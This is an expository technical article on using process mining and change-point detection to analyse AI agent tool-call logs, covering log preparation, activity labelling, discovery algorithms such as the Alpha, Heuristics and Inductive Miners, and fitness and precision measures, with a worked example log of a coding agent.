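# Process mining and change-point detection on AI agent tool-call logs

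## Agent tool-call logs, process mining and change-point detection

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by calling other programs, such as a search function, a file editor, a database or a command-line shell. Most agent systems log these calls, and the people who run them want to use the logs to find out which part of a task the agent was doing at a given moment, whether it followed the procedure, and whether its behaviour has changed since last month. Two established fields, both much older than language-model agents, work on records of this kind. Process mining reconstructs and checks procedures from the event logs of organisations. Change-point detection locates when a sequence of data starts to follow a different pattern.

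### How an agent produces a log

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The developer sends the model an instruction, a list of tools and the input format for each tool. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the model requests a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result in the next message. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools or something else, such as a length limit, ends it.

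A tool call is an agent's request to use a tool, together with the tool's name, the arguments and the result. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. The trace of a run is the ordered record of its tool calls.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a simulated coffee shop. A customer asks for an espresso. The log entry for the model's turn records the model's name, 372 input tokens (units of text), 27 output tokens and a duration of 691 milliseconds. The next entry is a 3.7-second call to a tool named "process_order", with the order and the customer as arguments.

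Many logs contain less detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommend recording the tool's name and, where available, an identifier and a type for the call. A failed call also gets an error class. Arguments and results are opt-in, with a warning that either may contain sensitive information. An operator who keeps the defaults therefore gets something close to a names-only trace, which is just the sequence of tool names. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs can lack the evidence an analyst needs, and that two records in the same format can mean different things.

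### Process mining

Process mining starts from an event log: a collection of traces in which every event has a case, an activity, and a time or position. At an insurance company the case might be a claim and the activity "check policy". For an agent the natural case is a run, and the activity is a label such as "search" or "edit" that the analyst gives to each tool call. (Choosing those labels takes more judgement than one might expect.)

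Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, distinguish discovery from conformance checking. Discovery takes a log and produces a process model, a formal description of the activity sequences that are allowed or usual. Conformance checking compares a log with an existing model and measures where they disagree.

The simplest process model is the directly-follows graph. It has one node for each activity and an arrow for each pair of activities that occur in immediate succession, labeled with the number of times the pair occurs. For example, a coding agent might fix a bug in ten calls: search, read, read, search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit. The arrows from search to read and from edit to test each have a count of two, and five other arrows have a count of one. Further runs add to the counts and sometimes add an arrow.

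A graph of this kind records only which step directly follows which, so it can include paths that no run took. Suppose every run must put an edit through both the tests and a style checker, in either order, before submitting. If the log contains both orders, the graph has arrows from edit to each check, between the two checks in both directions, and from each check to submit. It therefore includes a path from edit to test to submit that skips the style checker, although no run in the log did that.

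A Petri net can rule out the shortcut. It consists of transitions, which stand for activities, and places, which hold tokens. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place leading out. In this example, "edit" puts one token in a place leading to the tests and another in a place leading to the style checker. "Submit" requires a token from each check, so the checks can run in either order but neither can be skipped.

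Fitness measures how much of the observed behaviour a model can reproduce, but by itself it is a poor guide to the model's quality. Rozinat and van der Aalst draw a Petri net that allows the activities of an insurance claim in any order. This net, which process miners call a flower model, fits every possible log of those activities perfectly but gives no information about how claims are handled. Measuring precision as well addresses this problem, because precision falls as the model allows more behaviour beyond what was observed.

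Some of the first data used in process mining came from software development. In the mid-1990s, Cook and Wolf's *Automating Process Discovery through Event-Data Analysis* introduced the term "process discovery" for deriving a formal model from the events of an ongoing process. They wanted an alternative to writing such models by hand, which Cook and Wolf (1996), in *Discovering Models of Software Processes from Event-Based Data*, described as difficult, costly and error-prone. Process mining developed as a discipline around Wil van der Aalst at Eindhoven University of Technology in the late 1990s, and RWTH Aachen University now counts more than 35 commercial vendors.

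### Change-point detection

A change point is the position in a sequence where the distribution generating the items changes. In the textbook case, items before the change are drawn independently from one distribution, F₀, and items after it are drawn independently from another, F₁. The analyst sees only the items and has to work out whether and where the change occurred.

Offline detection works on a finished sequence and can compare both sides of every candidate position. For example, the ten-call trace above consists of five "look" calls (search, read) followed by five "act" calls (edit, test, submit). A single distribution for the whole trace gives each type a probability of one half, so the trace has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the trace is cut after the fourth call, the left part is all looks and has probability 1. The right part has one look and five acts, so its probability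 is (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or about 0.067. Cutting after the fifth call instead leaves only one type of call in each part and raises the total probability to 1, so the best single change point is between the last read and the first edit. An extra cut can never lower the total probability, because each part gets its own best-fitting distribution. A practical method therefore needs a penalty for each cut to avoid splitting the trace too many times.

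An online detector must determine whether a change has occurred while events are still arriving. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives the general method, which is to compute a statistic from all the data so far and raise an alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold. At call six, the data include only one edit, which might be a brief digression. If the detector raises the alarm at call eight instead, the detection delay is two events. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, and only better data can avoid this tradeoff.

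Xie also points out that the textbook case has a weakness here, because the steps of a system built on a language model depend on one another. An agent that alternates between editing and testing is behaving steadily, even though every item differs from the one before it. For such data, a detector should monitor the distribution of the next item given the past.

Online change-point detection is decades older than process mining. E. S. Page published "Continuous inspection schemes" in *Biometrika* in 1954, and Gary Lorden's "Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution" followed in 1971. *Bistable by Construction* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, cites both. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the classical cumulative-sum alarm to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is.

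### Phases, deviations and drift

"Detecting changes in agent behaviour" may mean any of three things, and the methods for them need different data.

They may want to know where phases begin and end in a run. A phase is a contiguous stretch of the run devoted to one recognisable part of the task. In the example, the coding agent spends five calls finding the faulty code and the next four repairing and testing it. The answer is a position inside one trace, and it doesn't imply that anything went wrong.

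Someone studying the logs may also want to know whether a run deviates from a prescribed procedure or a learned norm. Suppose a team requires its agent to run the tests after its last edit, and one run goes search, read, edit, submit. The run has clear phases but breaks the rule because it skips the tests. Rozinat and van der Aalst call a model prescriptive if it specifies how work should be done and descriptive if it only captures how work is done. A deviation from a prescriptive model is a violation, but a deviation from a descriptive one may only mean that the bug was unusual.

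The last possibility is that the norm itself has shifted through concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the runs. Suppose that in March a coding agent reproduces the bug before its first edit in nine out of ten runs, but after a model update it does so in only four out of ten. Both kinds of run occur before and after the update, so no single run looks odd. The change is visible only in the proportions across many runs in time order.

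People confuse phases with drift partly because the same change-point method can be used to find both. It finds phases when each item in the sequence is a tool call, and drift when each item is a score for a whole run. This confusion causes practical problems. A monitor that expects a constant mix of tools will raise an alarm every time an agent moves normally from reading to editing. After drift, a checker that still uses the old norm can report many deviant runs when the agent changed only once.

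### Why agents are a hard case

Vu and colleagues observe that the controls companies place on business processes are designed for processes that run in repeatable ways. Rozinat and van der Aalst's insurance example is repeatable in this sense, since all 4,371 claims in one of their invented logs follow one of three sequences. Agents choose their own order of work, which varies from run to run.

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a toy calculator built from three cooperating agents 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and the paths varied between runs. Some runs called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none, because the language model had added brackets unprompted. In most runs the manager agent, whose job was to delegate, did arithmetic itself. Fournier and colleagues separate variability that the developer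 specified from variability that the developer did not. This seems the right distinction, but it can't be drawn from the log alone, so they had to compare the discovered model with the agents' written instructions.

A different order of tool calls is not necessarily worse. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a medical agent that must refer a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to two departments, in either order. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of a code-question agent with identical prompts, different traces and the same correct answer. The log also does not show which orderings matter. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that traces rarely record which calls depended on the results of others.

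Variation also raises the number of runs an analyst needs. If an agent takes a path 1% of the time, the analyst needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, according to the formula Fournier and colleagues use.

Repetition also makes process discovery harder. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of tens to hundreds of steps in which a coding agent cycles through searching, editing and executing. Once a log contains enough cycles, almost any activity has followed almost any other at some point, so a discovery algorithm tends to produce a "flower model", which permits nearly any sequence of activities. Cho and colleagues report that standard miners produced flower models with low precision on agent traces.

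General-purpose tools make this problem worse. A business system logs "check policy" when someone checks a policy, but a coding agent may list files, patch a program and run its tests all through the same shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents' actions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, into ten types. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost two million tool calls from coding sessions with real users, also splits shell commands into several categories. Even a narrower tool can have different uses within a job. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, the version-control program git is common among the first calls after a request, when the agent is checking the state of the project, and is the most frequent last call, when the agent saves its work. The arguments distinguish these uses, but default logging leaves them out.

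Agent traces still contain plenty of structure to recover. Across twelve public datasets, Cho and colleagues found that knowing the previous activity reduced uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy, by 51 to 68%. But this may not be the structure that people care about.

### Phases and change points need not coincide

A change point is a statistical property of a sequence, even if a detector can only estimate its location, whereas a phase depends on what a person counts as one part of the task. Published schemes disagree about that. For example, a coding agent may write a short script to reproduce a bug before fixing it. The harness-design study treats reproduction as a separate phase. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) classifies the script as validation, along with ordinary test runs. *TrajMark* (2026) groups reproducing a defect with editing code and running tests. An agent that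 goes straight from the script to the fix therefore crosses a boundary under the first two schemes but not under *TrajMark*'s.

Some labels depend on earlier calls as well as the current one. *Timeline-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on video editing, labels a film-rendering command "building", or "repairing" if the agent has already checked an earlier version of the same output. A command that fits several phases gets whichever comes latest in a fixed list, which is a reasonable rule but still a convention. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) uses a language model to assign four phases: explore, localize, implement and verify. Under those labels, GPT-5 merged the first two phases into the last two, while Qwen3-coder and Gemini spread their time more evenly, so even an agreed set of phases may be much easier to find in one model's runs than in another's.

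Change points in the tool names don't always match changes of phase. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) defines a phase as the part of a run in which the agent works from one hypothesis about the bug. An agent can start a new phase by switching hypotheses while it continues searching and reading at the same rate, which leaves no change point in the tool names. In that study, the agent declares each new hypothesis as it works, and these declarations mark the phase boundaries. A change point can also occur without a new phase. If an agent's search tool breaks and it searches through the shell instead, the tool names change abruptly even though the agent is still looking for the same bug.

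## Preparing an event log from tool calls

To turn a tool call into an event, the analyst must assign it a case and an activity. The definition of an event in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) also allows other attributes, which for an agent might include a token count or an error. Agent logs supply the time, but the analyst chooses the case and the activity, and every later result depends on those choices.

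### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time, attributes and usually a link to the parent span that started it. (OpenTelemetry calls a whole tree of spans a trace, which is different from the trace of a run.) OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguish operations such as "chat" for a call to the language model, "invoke_agent" for starting an agent and "execute_tool" for running a tool. An agent's span can include its name and version, the model, the token counts, an error type and an identifier for the conversation.

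If the operator opts in to recording content, the log also includes the tool calls' arguments and results. In OpenTelemetry's example, a model requests "get_weather" for Paris and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". The request and result have the same call identifier, so an analyst can match them even if other events come between them.

The attribute names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. Under the transition plan, existing software keeps emitting the version it already used unless the operator opts in to the newest one, so two agents in the same company may log the same call differently. Honeycomb, a monitoring software vendor, describes how to rename attributes before analysis.

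### Choosing the case

Traditional process mining assumes that each event refers to exactly one case. *Time and Relations into Focus* (2025) gives the example of a parcel. With agents, the case could be a run, a session, a subtask or a subagent.

A run is usually the best choice because it has one instruction and a definite end. But the log may identify sessions instead, and one session can contain many tasks. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 long coding sessions from one developer's workstation. The sessions contained 1,252 prompts, about 30 per session, and the three longest were mainly about three different kinds of work.

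Suppose one session contains ten bug fixes, each starting with a search and ending with a submission. If the analyst treats the session as the case, the directly-follows graph gains an arrow from submit to search with a count of nine, although no bug fix contains that step. The analyst also can't compute the share of fixes that skipped the tests, because the log has only one trace.

Treating each session as a case makes more sense when studying the conversation itself. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this to map the routes a conversation can take, with the user's messages and the agent's responses as events.

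Using subtasks as cases lets an analyst compare, for example, every attempt to fix a login problem across many runs, but the runs must first be divided into subtasks. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to do this, and its divisions scored 0.764 against human ones on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Mistakes in the divisions carry over into the event log.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work. Honeycomb recommends that each subagent log its calls under its own name, while the calling agent logs the "invoke_agent" span. The analyst can then group calls by subagent or follow the parent links to reassemble the whole run.

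### Events that belong to several objects

Neither grouping works perfectly when agents share work. Suppose a lead agent starts two subagents, which each search the code and edit a different file. The lead agent then runs the test suite once on both edits. If each subagent is a case, the test belongs to both cases, so the analyst has to copy it into both traces and the log shows two tests instead of one. If the whole run is a case, the subagents' calls are interleaved, and the graph may have an arrow from one subagent's edit to the other's search. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) calls the duplication convergence and the interleaving divergence.

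An object-centric event log avoids both problems by letting an event refer to several objects. *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes* (2026) defines each event as an identifier, an activity, a time, a set of attributes and a set of references to typed objects. Its example is a warehouse packing event that refers to two orders, one package and two items. The shared test would refer to one run, two subagents and two files. *EHHN* (2026), a paper on predicting the next activity, defines an object's trace as the ordered events that involve the object. The test can therefore appear in both files' traces even though the log stores it once.

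This format suits systems in which agents edit the same files, hand work to one another or deal with several customer requests at once. For one agent working on one task, an ordinary log is simpler and loses little information.

However, multi-agent logs often lack the necessary links. The spans identify agents and conversations, but file names are in the tool-call arguments, which many operators don't record. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture local calls more consistently than interactions between agents. If a log records each agent's part in a handover separately, it also needs something that connects the two records.

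Most discovery and checking algorithms also expect ordinary traces, so the analyst eventually has to choose an object type and flatten the log around it. It makes sense to keep the object-centric log and flatten it separately for each question. Totals should come from the events stored in the object-centric log, because flattening can reintroduce duplicates.

### Which events to keep

A log of agent activity may contain model calls, messages, tool requests, tool results and the software's bookkeeping. Keeping all of them can make an agent look more predictable than it is. In the customer-service data that Cho and colleagues used, the event after a request for order details was always the tool's result. This regularity comes from the message format, not the agent's choices. For most questions about procedure, it is better to combine the request and the result into one event.

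Some events reveal the outcome being studied. One of Cho and colleagues' datasets covers navigation on mobile phones, and each run in it ends with the event "COMPLETE" or "INCOMPLETE". A failure predictor given this event gets a perfect score without using the rest of the run.

Failed calls should stay in the log with the error recorded. A coding agent often causes an error deliberately to reproduce a bug, so a failed call can be part of good work. It is harder to decide whether to keep calls that only update the agent's plan. They matter for a study of planning, but in a study of bug fixing they separate steps that would otherwise be adjacent.

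One call may also contain several steps. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that models with good command-line skills combine several operations in one call when the shell is their only general-purpose tool. A single command might search for a function, edit it and run the tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) split such calls into their parts in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. Splitting requires some care because a shell may skip later parts of a command if an earlier one fails.

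### Ordering parallel calls

Agents can request several tools at once. In the harness-design study, tools that only read data could run concurrently within one model turn. If an agent requests a search and a file read together and the analyst sorts events by finishing time, the search comes first in some runs and the read in others. The directly-follows graph then has arrows in both directions between the two tools, which look like a loop but reflect only the speed of the tools.

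A fixed sorting rule prevents this. *EHHN* sorts events by time and breaks ties with an index. The times of parallel calls may differ by a few milliseconds, so sorting by turn number and then by the call's position in the request is more stable. The order within a turn still has no behavioural meaning, so the log should keep the turn number for methods that can handle simultaneous events.

Even calls in a definite order may not depend on each other. *AgentTrails* points out that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, while a later call may reuse a result from many steps earlier. Its alternative is a provenance graph, which connects each call to the data it used and produced.

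### Labels from tool names

The easiest way to assign activities is to use the names of the tools. This works well if each tool does one job. The telecom part of the customer-service benchmark that Cho and colleagues used has 42 activities, including separate ones for network diagnostics, SIM cards and billing. Their SWE-smith coding dataset has only nine, and one of its tools is a general-purpose shell. (A developer who renames a tool also changes these labels, which can look like drift.)

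Zheng and colleagues show that a general label can hide what an agent was doing. In the three failed attempts they examined to deploy a Git server with password access, the agents used 105 operations to try to diagnose authentication, and 102 of these were labeled only "run". Another 97 operations, unrelated to authentication, had the same label, so selecting every "run" operation would have given a nearly even mix of authentication and other work.

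Grouping the operations into broader kinds didn't help, because it scattered the authentication work across six categories, with 39% under "execute", 22% under "version control", 19% under "edit" and the rest under three others. A language model that read the prompts, commands and outputs could group the work under "diagnose authentication". This group accounted for 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens, so it's worth keeping token counts as an attribute.

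### Labels from commands, arguments and results

More detailed labels can come from the command, its arguments and the result. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (April 2026) uses fixed text-matching rules to assign one of 13 symbols to each step in a coding agent's run, and applies these rules to 9,374 runs by 19 agents.

| Group | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Locate | Lb: browse a whole file; Lt: read a chosen part; Ls: search |
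| Patch | P: clean edit; Ps: edit followed by a syntax error; Pi: edit followed by an import error; Pr: another edit to the same file |
| Validate | Vp: test passes; Vf: test fails; Ve: test run hits a runtime error; Vr: reproduction script |
| Other | E: set up the environment; G: general, such as submit or change directory |

Earlier schemes had four or eight types of action and ignored the result, so edit, test, edit, test would look the same whether or not the second edit fixed a failure. When the labels include the result, the sequence is P-Vf-Pr-Vp if the second edit fixes the failure and P-Vf-Pr-Vf if it doesn't.

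These rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they depend on conventions. The rule for Vr looks for file names such as those starting with "reproduce_", so the label may change if an agent calls its script something else. A second edit that causes a syntax error matches the descriptions of both Pr and Ps, so the analyst has to decide which takes priority. Including results in the labels also mixes the agent's behaviour with that of its environment. If someone breaks the test suite, Vp turns into Vf even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

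In a pilot experiment, *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) compared three ways of representing runs to detect loops. The first used tool names, the second used labels very close to the 13 symbols, and the third described each step by numerical features such as output length, running time and whether there was an error. The Sequitur algorithm searched the tool names and the labels for repeated sequences, and the Matrix Profile algorithm searched the numerical features for nearly identical segments.

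The agents attempted 30 Python bug fixes with each of two language models. In the runs without intervention, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the detector found three loops from tool names, one from the functional labels and 36 from the numerical features. With Qwen3-Coder-Plus, it found four, one and 19, respectively. After examining the detections, Yang and colleagues concluded that tool names alone could not distinguish reasonable iteration from unproductive loops.

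That conclusion is plausible, but the counts do not measure accuracy, because the three methods define a loop differently and the researchers had no complete list of real loops to compare them with. They checked one such run by hand and judged six of the eight alarms from the numerical features to be justified. The experiment also gives no evidence that functional labels solve the problem, since they produced the fewest detections.

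### Labels from context

An agent can use the same command for different purposes, such as running a test to find a bug or to confirm that it has fixed one. Liu and colleagues encountered this when they built Graphectory, a graph representation of agent runs, and applied it to 4,000 attempts at fixing software bugs. Two researchers and GPT-5 independently assigned each type of action to localisation (finding the fault), patching, validation or a general category for anything else. All three identified some tools that belonged to more than one phase.

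The algorithm first checks whether an action has only one possible phase. If it has several, the algorithm checks whether the command involves a test file and whether the agent has already made a patch. The main rules are as follows.

| Action | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an application file | Patching | Patching |
| Create or edit a test file | Localisation | Validation |
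| View or search application code | Localisation | Localisation |
| View or search a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Run Python or the test tool pytest | Localisation | Validation |

These labels are closer to what people mean by phases than tool names are, but they build part of the expected order into the data. A pytest command can count as validation only after the agent has patched something, so a model that shows validation after patching partly reflects the labelling rule. The rule can also mislabel test runs. If an agent adds a temporary print statement to the application to investigate a bug, the algorithm treats this as a patch and labels later test runs as validation, even though the agent is still looking for the fault.

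Some systems provide other kinds of context. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) groups model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. This works when each step of a workflow has its own prompt, but it can't separate the stages of a coding agent that uses one prompt throughout.

A language model can also write the labels. In the study of conversational workflows, a model reads all the sessions, creates a shared vocabulary and then labels each turn, so that differently worded requests for confirmation become one activity. The analyst should save and reuse that vocabulary, because a new one might mean that this month's log can't be compared with last month's.

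### Why stable fitness says little about labels

Cho and colleagues tested different labellings on two coding datasets and measured replay fitness, the share of events in a trace that their process model could follow. Fitness was at least 0.999 in every case, even when the labels recorded only the role of each message, such as user or assistant, which left four symbols in one dataset and two in the other. This seems to suggest that the choice of labels hardly matters, but the test compared only one coarse labelling with one finer one, because the three finer labellings were identical to each other on both datasets.

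Fitness does not depend on what the labels in a log mean. If an analyst swaps the labels "read" and "submit" throughout a log, the trace search-read-edit-test-submit becomes search-submit-edit-test-read, which makes no sense as an account of the work. But the model built from the swapped log has the same shape and the same fitness as the original.

Merging labels usually makes a log easier to fit. If the training runs contain a read after a search, and the analyst renames both activities "look", then the model allows one look after another. It will accept every search-read pair in new data, along with read-search, search-search and read-read. In the extreme case, every event has the same label and the model is a single loop with perfect fitness. (Cho and colleagues' model also discards some transitions that occur only once, so merging can occasionally have a small effect in the other direction.)

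A better test of a labelling is whether it helps answer the analyst's question. Cho and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether finer labels help predict failure. On the SWE-agent coding dataset, a simple measure based on two symbols had an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.659 for 18 symbols. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance.) In a comparison across twelve datasets, the finer labels did at least as well as the coarse ones on ten. They improved AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20 on four datasets where the coarse labels had collapsed to three symbols or fewer. Three of those four came from the customer-service benchmark, where tool names carry most of the information about what the agent is doing.

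### A small example log

The worked examples use the following invented log of a coding agent. Each case is a run, and the five activities are search (S), read (R), edit (E), test (T) and submit (U).

| Trace | Number of runs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| S-R-E-T-U | 4 | 20 |
| S-R-S-R-E-T-U | 3 | 21 |
| S-R-E-T-E-T-U | 2 | 14 |
| S-R-E-U | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 59 |

The runs are numbered in the order of the table, so run 8 is the first of the two that edit and test twice. Its fourth call runs some tests through the shell. The raw record becomes one row of the event log in this way:

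| In the raw record | In the event log |
|---|---|
| Parent span: the agent invocation for run 8 | Case: 8 |
| Start time: 10:04:31; fourth call in the run | Time: 10:04:31; position: 4 |
| Tool: "bash"; command: "pytest tests/test_dates.py" | Activity: T |
| Result: one test failed and six passed | Outcome: fail |
| Call identifier: "call_8f2" | Source: "call_8f2" |

The label for this event comes from the command, because the tool name alone would have given the activity "bash" and not shown that it was a test. The outcome stays in a separate column, so an analyst can later split T into separate activities for failed and successful tests without returning to the raw logs. The call identifier can be used to find the original record if the label looks wrong.

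## Discovering a process model from many runs

A process model shows, in one picture, the usual order of steps across many runs, the steps an agent sometimes skips and the points where it goes back. Most discovery algorithms start from the directly-follows graph. The graph's counts for the ten runs in the example log are below, with the earlier activity on the left.

| | S | R | E | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
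| Search (S) | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read (R) | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit (E) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Test (T) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Most of the graph is a line from search to submit. Other arrows go back from read to search and from test to edit. A single arrow goes from edit to submit, from the run that skipped its tests.

To turn the graph into a model, an algorithm has to determine whether arrows in both directions between two activities mean a loop or that the order doesn't matter. It also has to determine whether an arrow with a count of one is a real option or an accident. The Alpha, Heuristics and Inductive Miners handle these two cases differently.

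### The Alpha Miner

Van der Aalst, Weijters and Maruster published the Alpha Miner in 2004. It uses the arrows but not their counts. If activity *a* has an arrow to *b* but *b* has none to *a*, it treats *a* as leading to *b*. If the arrows go both ways, it treats the two activities as parallel, meaning that they can happen in either order. In the example, read leads to edit, edit leads to submit and test leads to submit. Search and read count as parallel, and so do edit and test.

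The algorithm then builds a Petri net with one transition per activity. For each "leads to" relation, it adds a place between the two activities. The earlier activity puts a token in that place, and the later one removes it. The algorithm merges some of these places when activities are alternatives to each other, but that doesn't happen here. A start place holds one token for search, and submit puts a token in an end place.

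This works badly on the example log. No place connects search to read, so the net lets the agent read before it has searched. A second search has no token to consume, because the start place held only one. A second edit fails unless the agent has read another file. The run that skipped its tests causes the net to include a place between edit and submit, but that run still doesn't fit, because submit also needs a token from test. The net reproduces only the four plain S-R-E-T-U runs.

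The Alpha Miner therefore has trouble with short loops and does not filter out noise. An arrow that occurs once in ten thousand runs changes the net as much as one that occurs in every run.

### The Heuristics Miner

Weijters, van der Aalst and de Medeiros described the Heuristics Miner in 2006. It uses the counts to give each arrow a dependency score:

score(a → b) = (count of a→b − count of b→a) / (count of a→b + count of b→a + 1)

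A score near 1 means that *b* often follows *a* and *a* rarely follows *b*. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps the score low for pairs that occur only a few times. For the example log, the scores are:

| Arrow | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read → edit | 10/11 | 0.91 |
| Test → submit | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Edit → test | (11 − 2)/14 | 0.64 |
| Search → read | (13 − 3)/17 | 0.59 |
| Edit → submit | 1/2 | 0.50 |

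The analyst chooses a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.55 removes the arrow from edit to submit and keeps the rest.

Loops lower the ordinary score, so the miner scores them separately. For a loop between two activities, such as S and R, it adds the counts of S-R-S and R-S-R, then divides the total by the total plus one. Each pattern occurs three times, so this loop scores 6/7, or 0.86. The loop between edit and test scores 4/5, or 0.80, and both loops stay in the model.

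The miner also has to determine whether a fork is a choice or requires both branches. After a test, the agent may edit or submit. If it had to do both, edit and submit would often follow each other directly. They do so only once, while the agent goes from test to one of them eleven times. The miner divides 1 by 12 (the eleven moves plus one), gets a low score and treats the fork as a choice.

In the finished model, the agent searches and reads as often as needed, then edits and tests as often as needed, then submits. The model reproduces nine of the ten runs. It summarizes the agent's normal behavior well, but someone checking whether the agent follows the rules would most want to see the run that the miner discarded.

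### The Inductive Miner

The Inductive Miner produces a process tree, which combines activities with four operators: sequence, choice, parallel and loop. To split the problem into smaller ones, the algorithm looks at each stage for a "cut", a way of dividing the activities into groups so that the arrows between the groups match one of these operators.

In the example, an agent can get from search or read to edit or test, but never back. It can get to submit from any of these four. This pattern matches a sequence of three groups: search and read, edit and test, and submit. The algorithm cuts every run into three pieces, one for each group, and repeats the procedure on each group.

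For search (S) and read (R), seven of the pieces are S-R and three are S-R-S-R. No cut separates the two activities, so the miner uses a backup rule called a "fall-through". *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) explains that fall-throughs let the recursion continue. One such rule splits a piece wherever an activity that can end a piece is followed directly by one that can start a piece. This turns S-R-S-R into two copies of S-R, and the miner puts a loop around "search, then read".

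The same rule turns the edit and test pieces into eleven copies of E-T and one E. The miner therefore marks the test as optional and puts "edit, then optionally test" inside another loop.

This model reproduces all ten runs. *Process Discovery using Inductive Miner and Decomposition* (2016) lists this among the algorithm's guarantees, along with soundness, which roughly means that the model can always reach a proper end. But one skipped test made the test inside the loop optional, so the model also allows edit-edit-edit-submit, although no run in the log has two edits in a row.

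A variant of the algorithm handles noise by removing rare arrows before it looks for cuts. *An Interdisciplinary Comparison of Sequence Modeling Methods for Next-Element Prediction* (2018) describes the threshold for removal as a share of the number of sequences, so a threshold of 20% would remove the arrow from edit to submit here. If this variant still finds no cut, it returns a flower model, according to *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021).

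Process trees also have trouble with dependencies between distant steps. *Monotonicity-Guided Bottom-Up Petri Net Discovery* (Tacke genannt Unterberg, Mannel and van der Aalst, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that takes either a regular or a VIP order, makes any number of deliveries and then sends an invoice of the matching type. The Inductive Miner treats the order and the invoice as separate blocks, so its model lets a VIP order end with a regular invoice. An agent that needs approval for some kinds of task but not others would cause the same problem.

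### Measuring fitness and precision

There are several ways to measure fitness. A common one replays each run on the Petri net and counts tokens. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, gives the formula:

fitness = ½ (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining/produced)

A token is missing if an activity needs it but the place is empty, in which case the replay adds it and continues. A token is remaining if nothing has used it by the end. Replaying the ten example runs on the Alpha Miner's net consumes 55 tokens, of which 6 are missing, and produces 56, of which 7 remain. The fitness is 0.88 even though the model gets six of the ten runs wrong, because a single missing token lowers fitness only slightly when the rest of the run goes smoothly.

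To measure precision, an analyst can go through the log event by event and compare the activities the model allows next with those that occur in the log. For example, seven runs begin with S-R-E, and the next activity is either test or submit. The Inductive Miner's model also allows another edit at this point, so the runs use two of the three options. Precision is the total number of options used divided by the total number allowed, with each point weighted by the number of runs that reach it.

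In a flower model, every activity takes a token from one central place and immediately puts it back. No token is ever missing, so the model's fitness is always perfect. Its precision is low because it allows all five activities at every step. The table below compares the models on the example log.

| Model | Runs reproduced | Precision on those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4 of 10 | 0.38 |
| Heuristics (cutoff 0.55) | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
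| Inductive | 10 of 10 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 10 of 10 | 0.28 |

The flower model's precision would be lower with more activities, because more options would go unused at each step. This makes it risky to compare precision between logs with very different numbers of labels.

### How the miners perform on agent logs

In August 2026, Cho and colleagues tested the three miners as part of their study of twelve public agent datasets. They used the default settings of PM4Py, a Python library for process mining. They report individual results for ten of the datasets, including the SWE-agent coding runs and the telecom part of the customer-service benchmark.

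| Miner | Fitness, range | Precision, mean | SWE-agent: fitness, precision | Telecom: fitness, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.05–0.63 | 0.18 | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.46, 0.25 |
| Heuristics | 0.95–1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.80 |
| Inductive | 1.00 or just below | 0.25 | 1.00, 0.13 | 1.00, 0.42 |

The means for the Heuristics and Inductive Miners are those that Cho and colleagues state. The ten individual results average slightly less, at 0.42 and 0.24. (The Alpha mean comes from the same ten results.)

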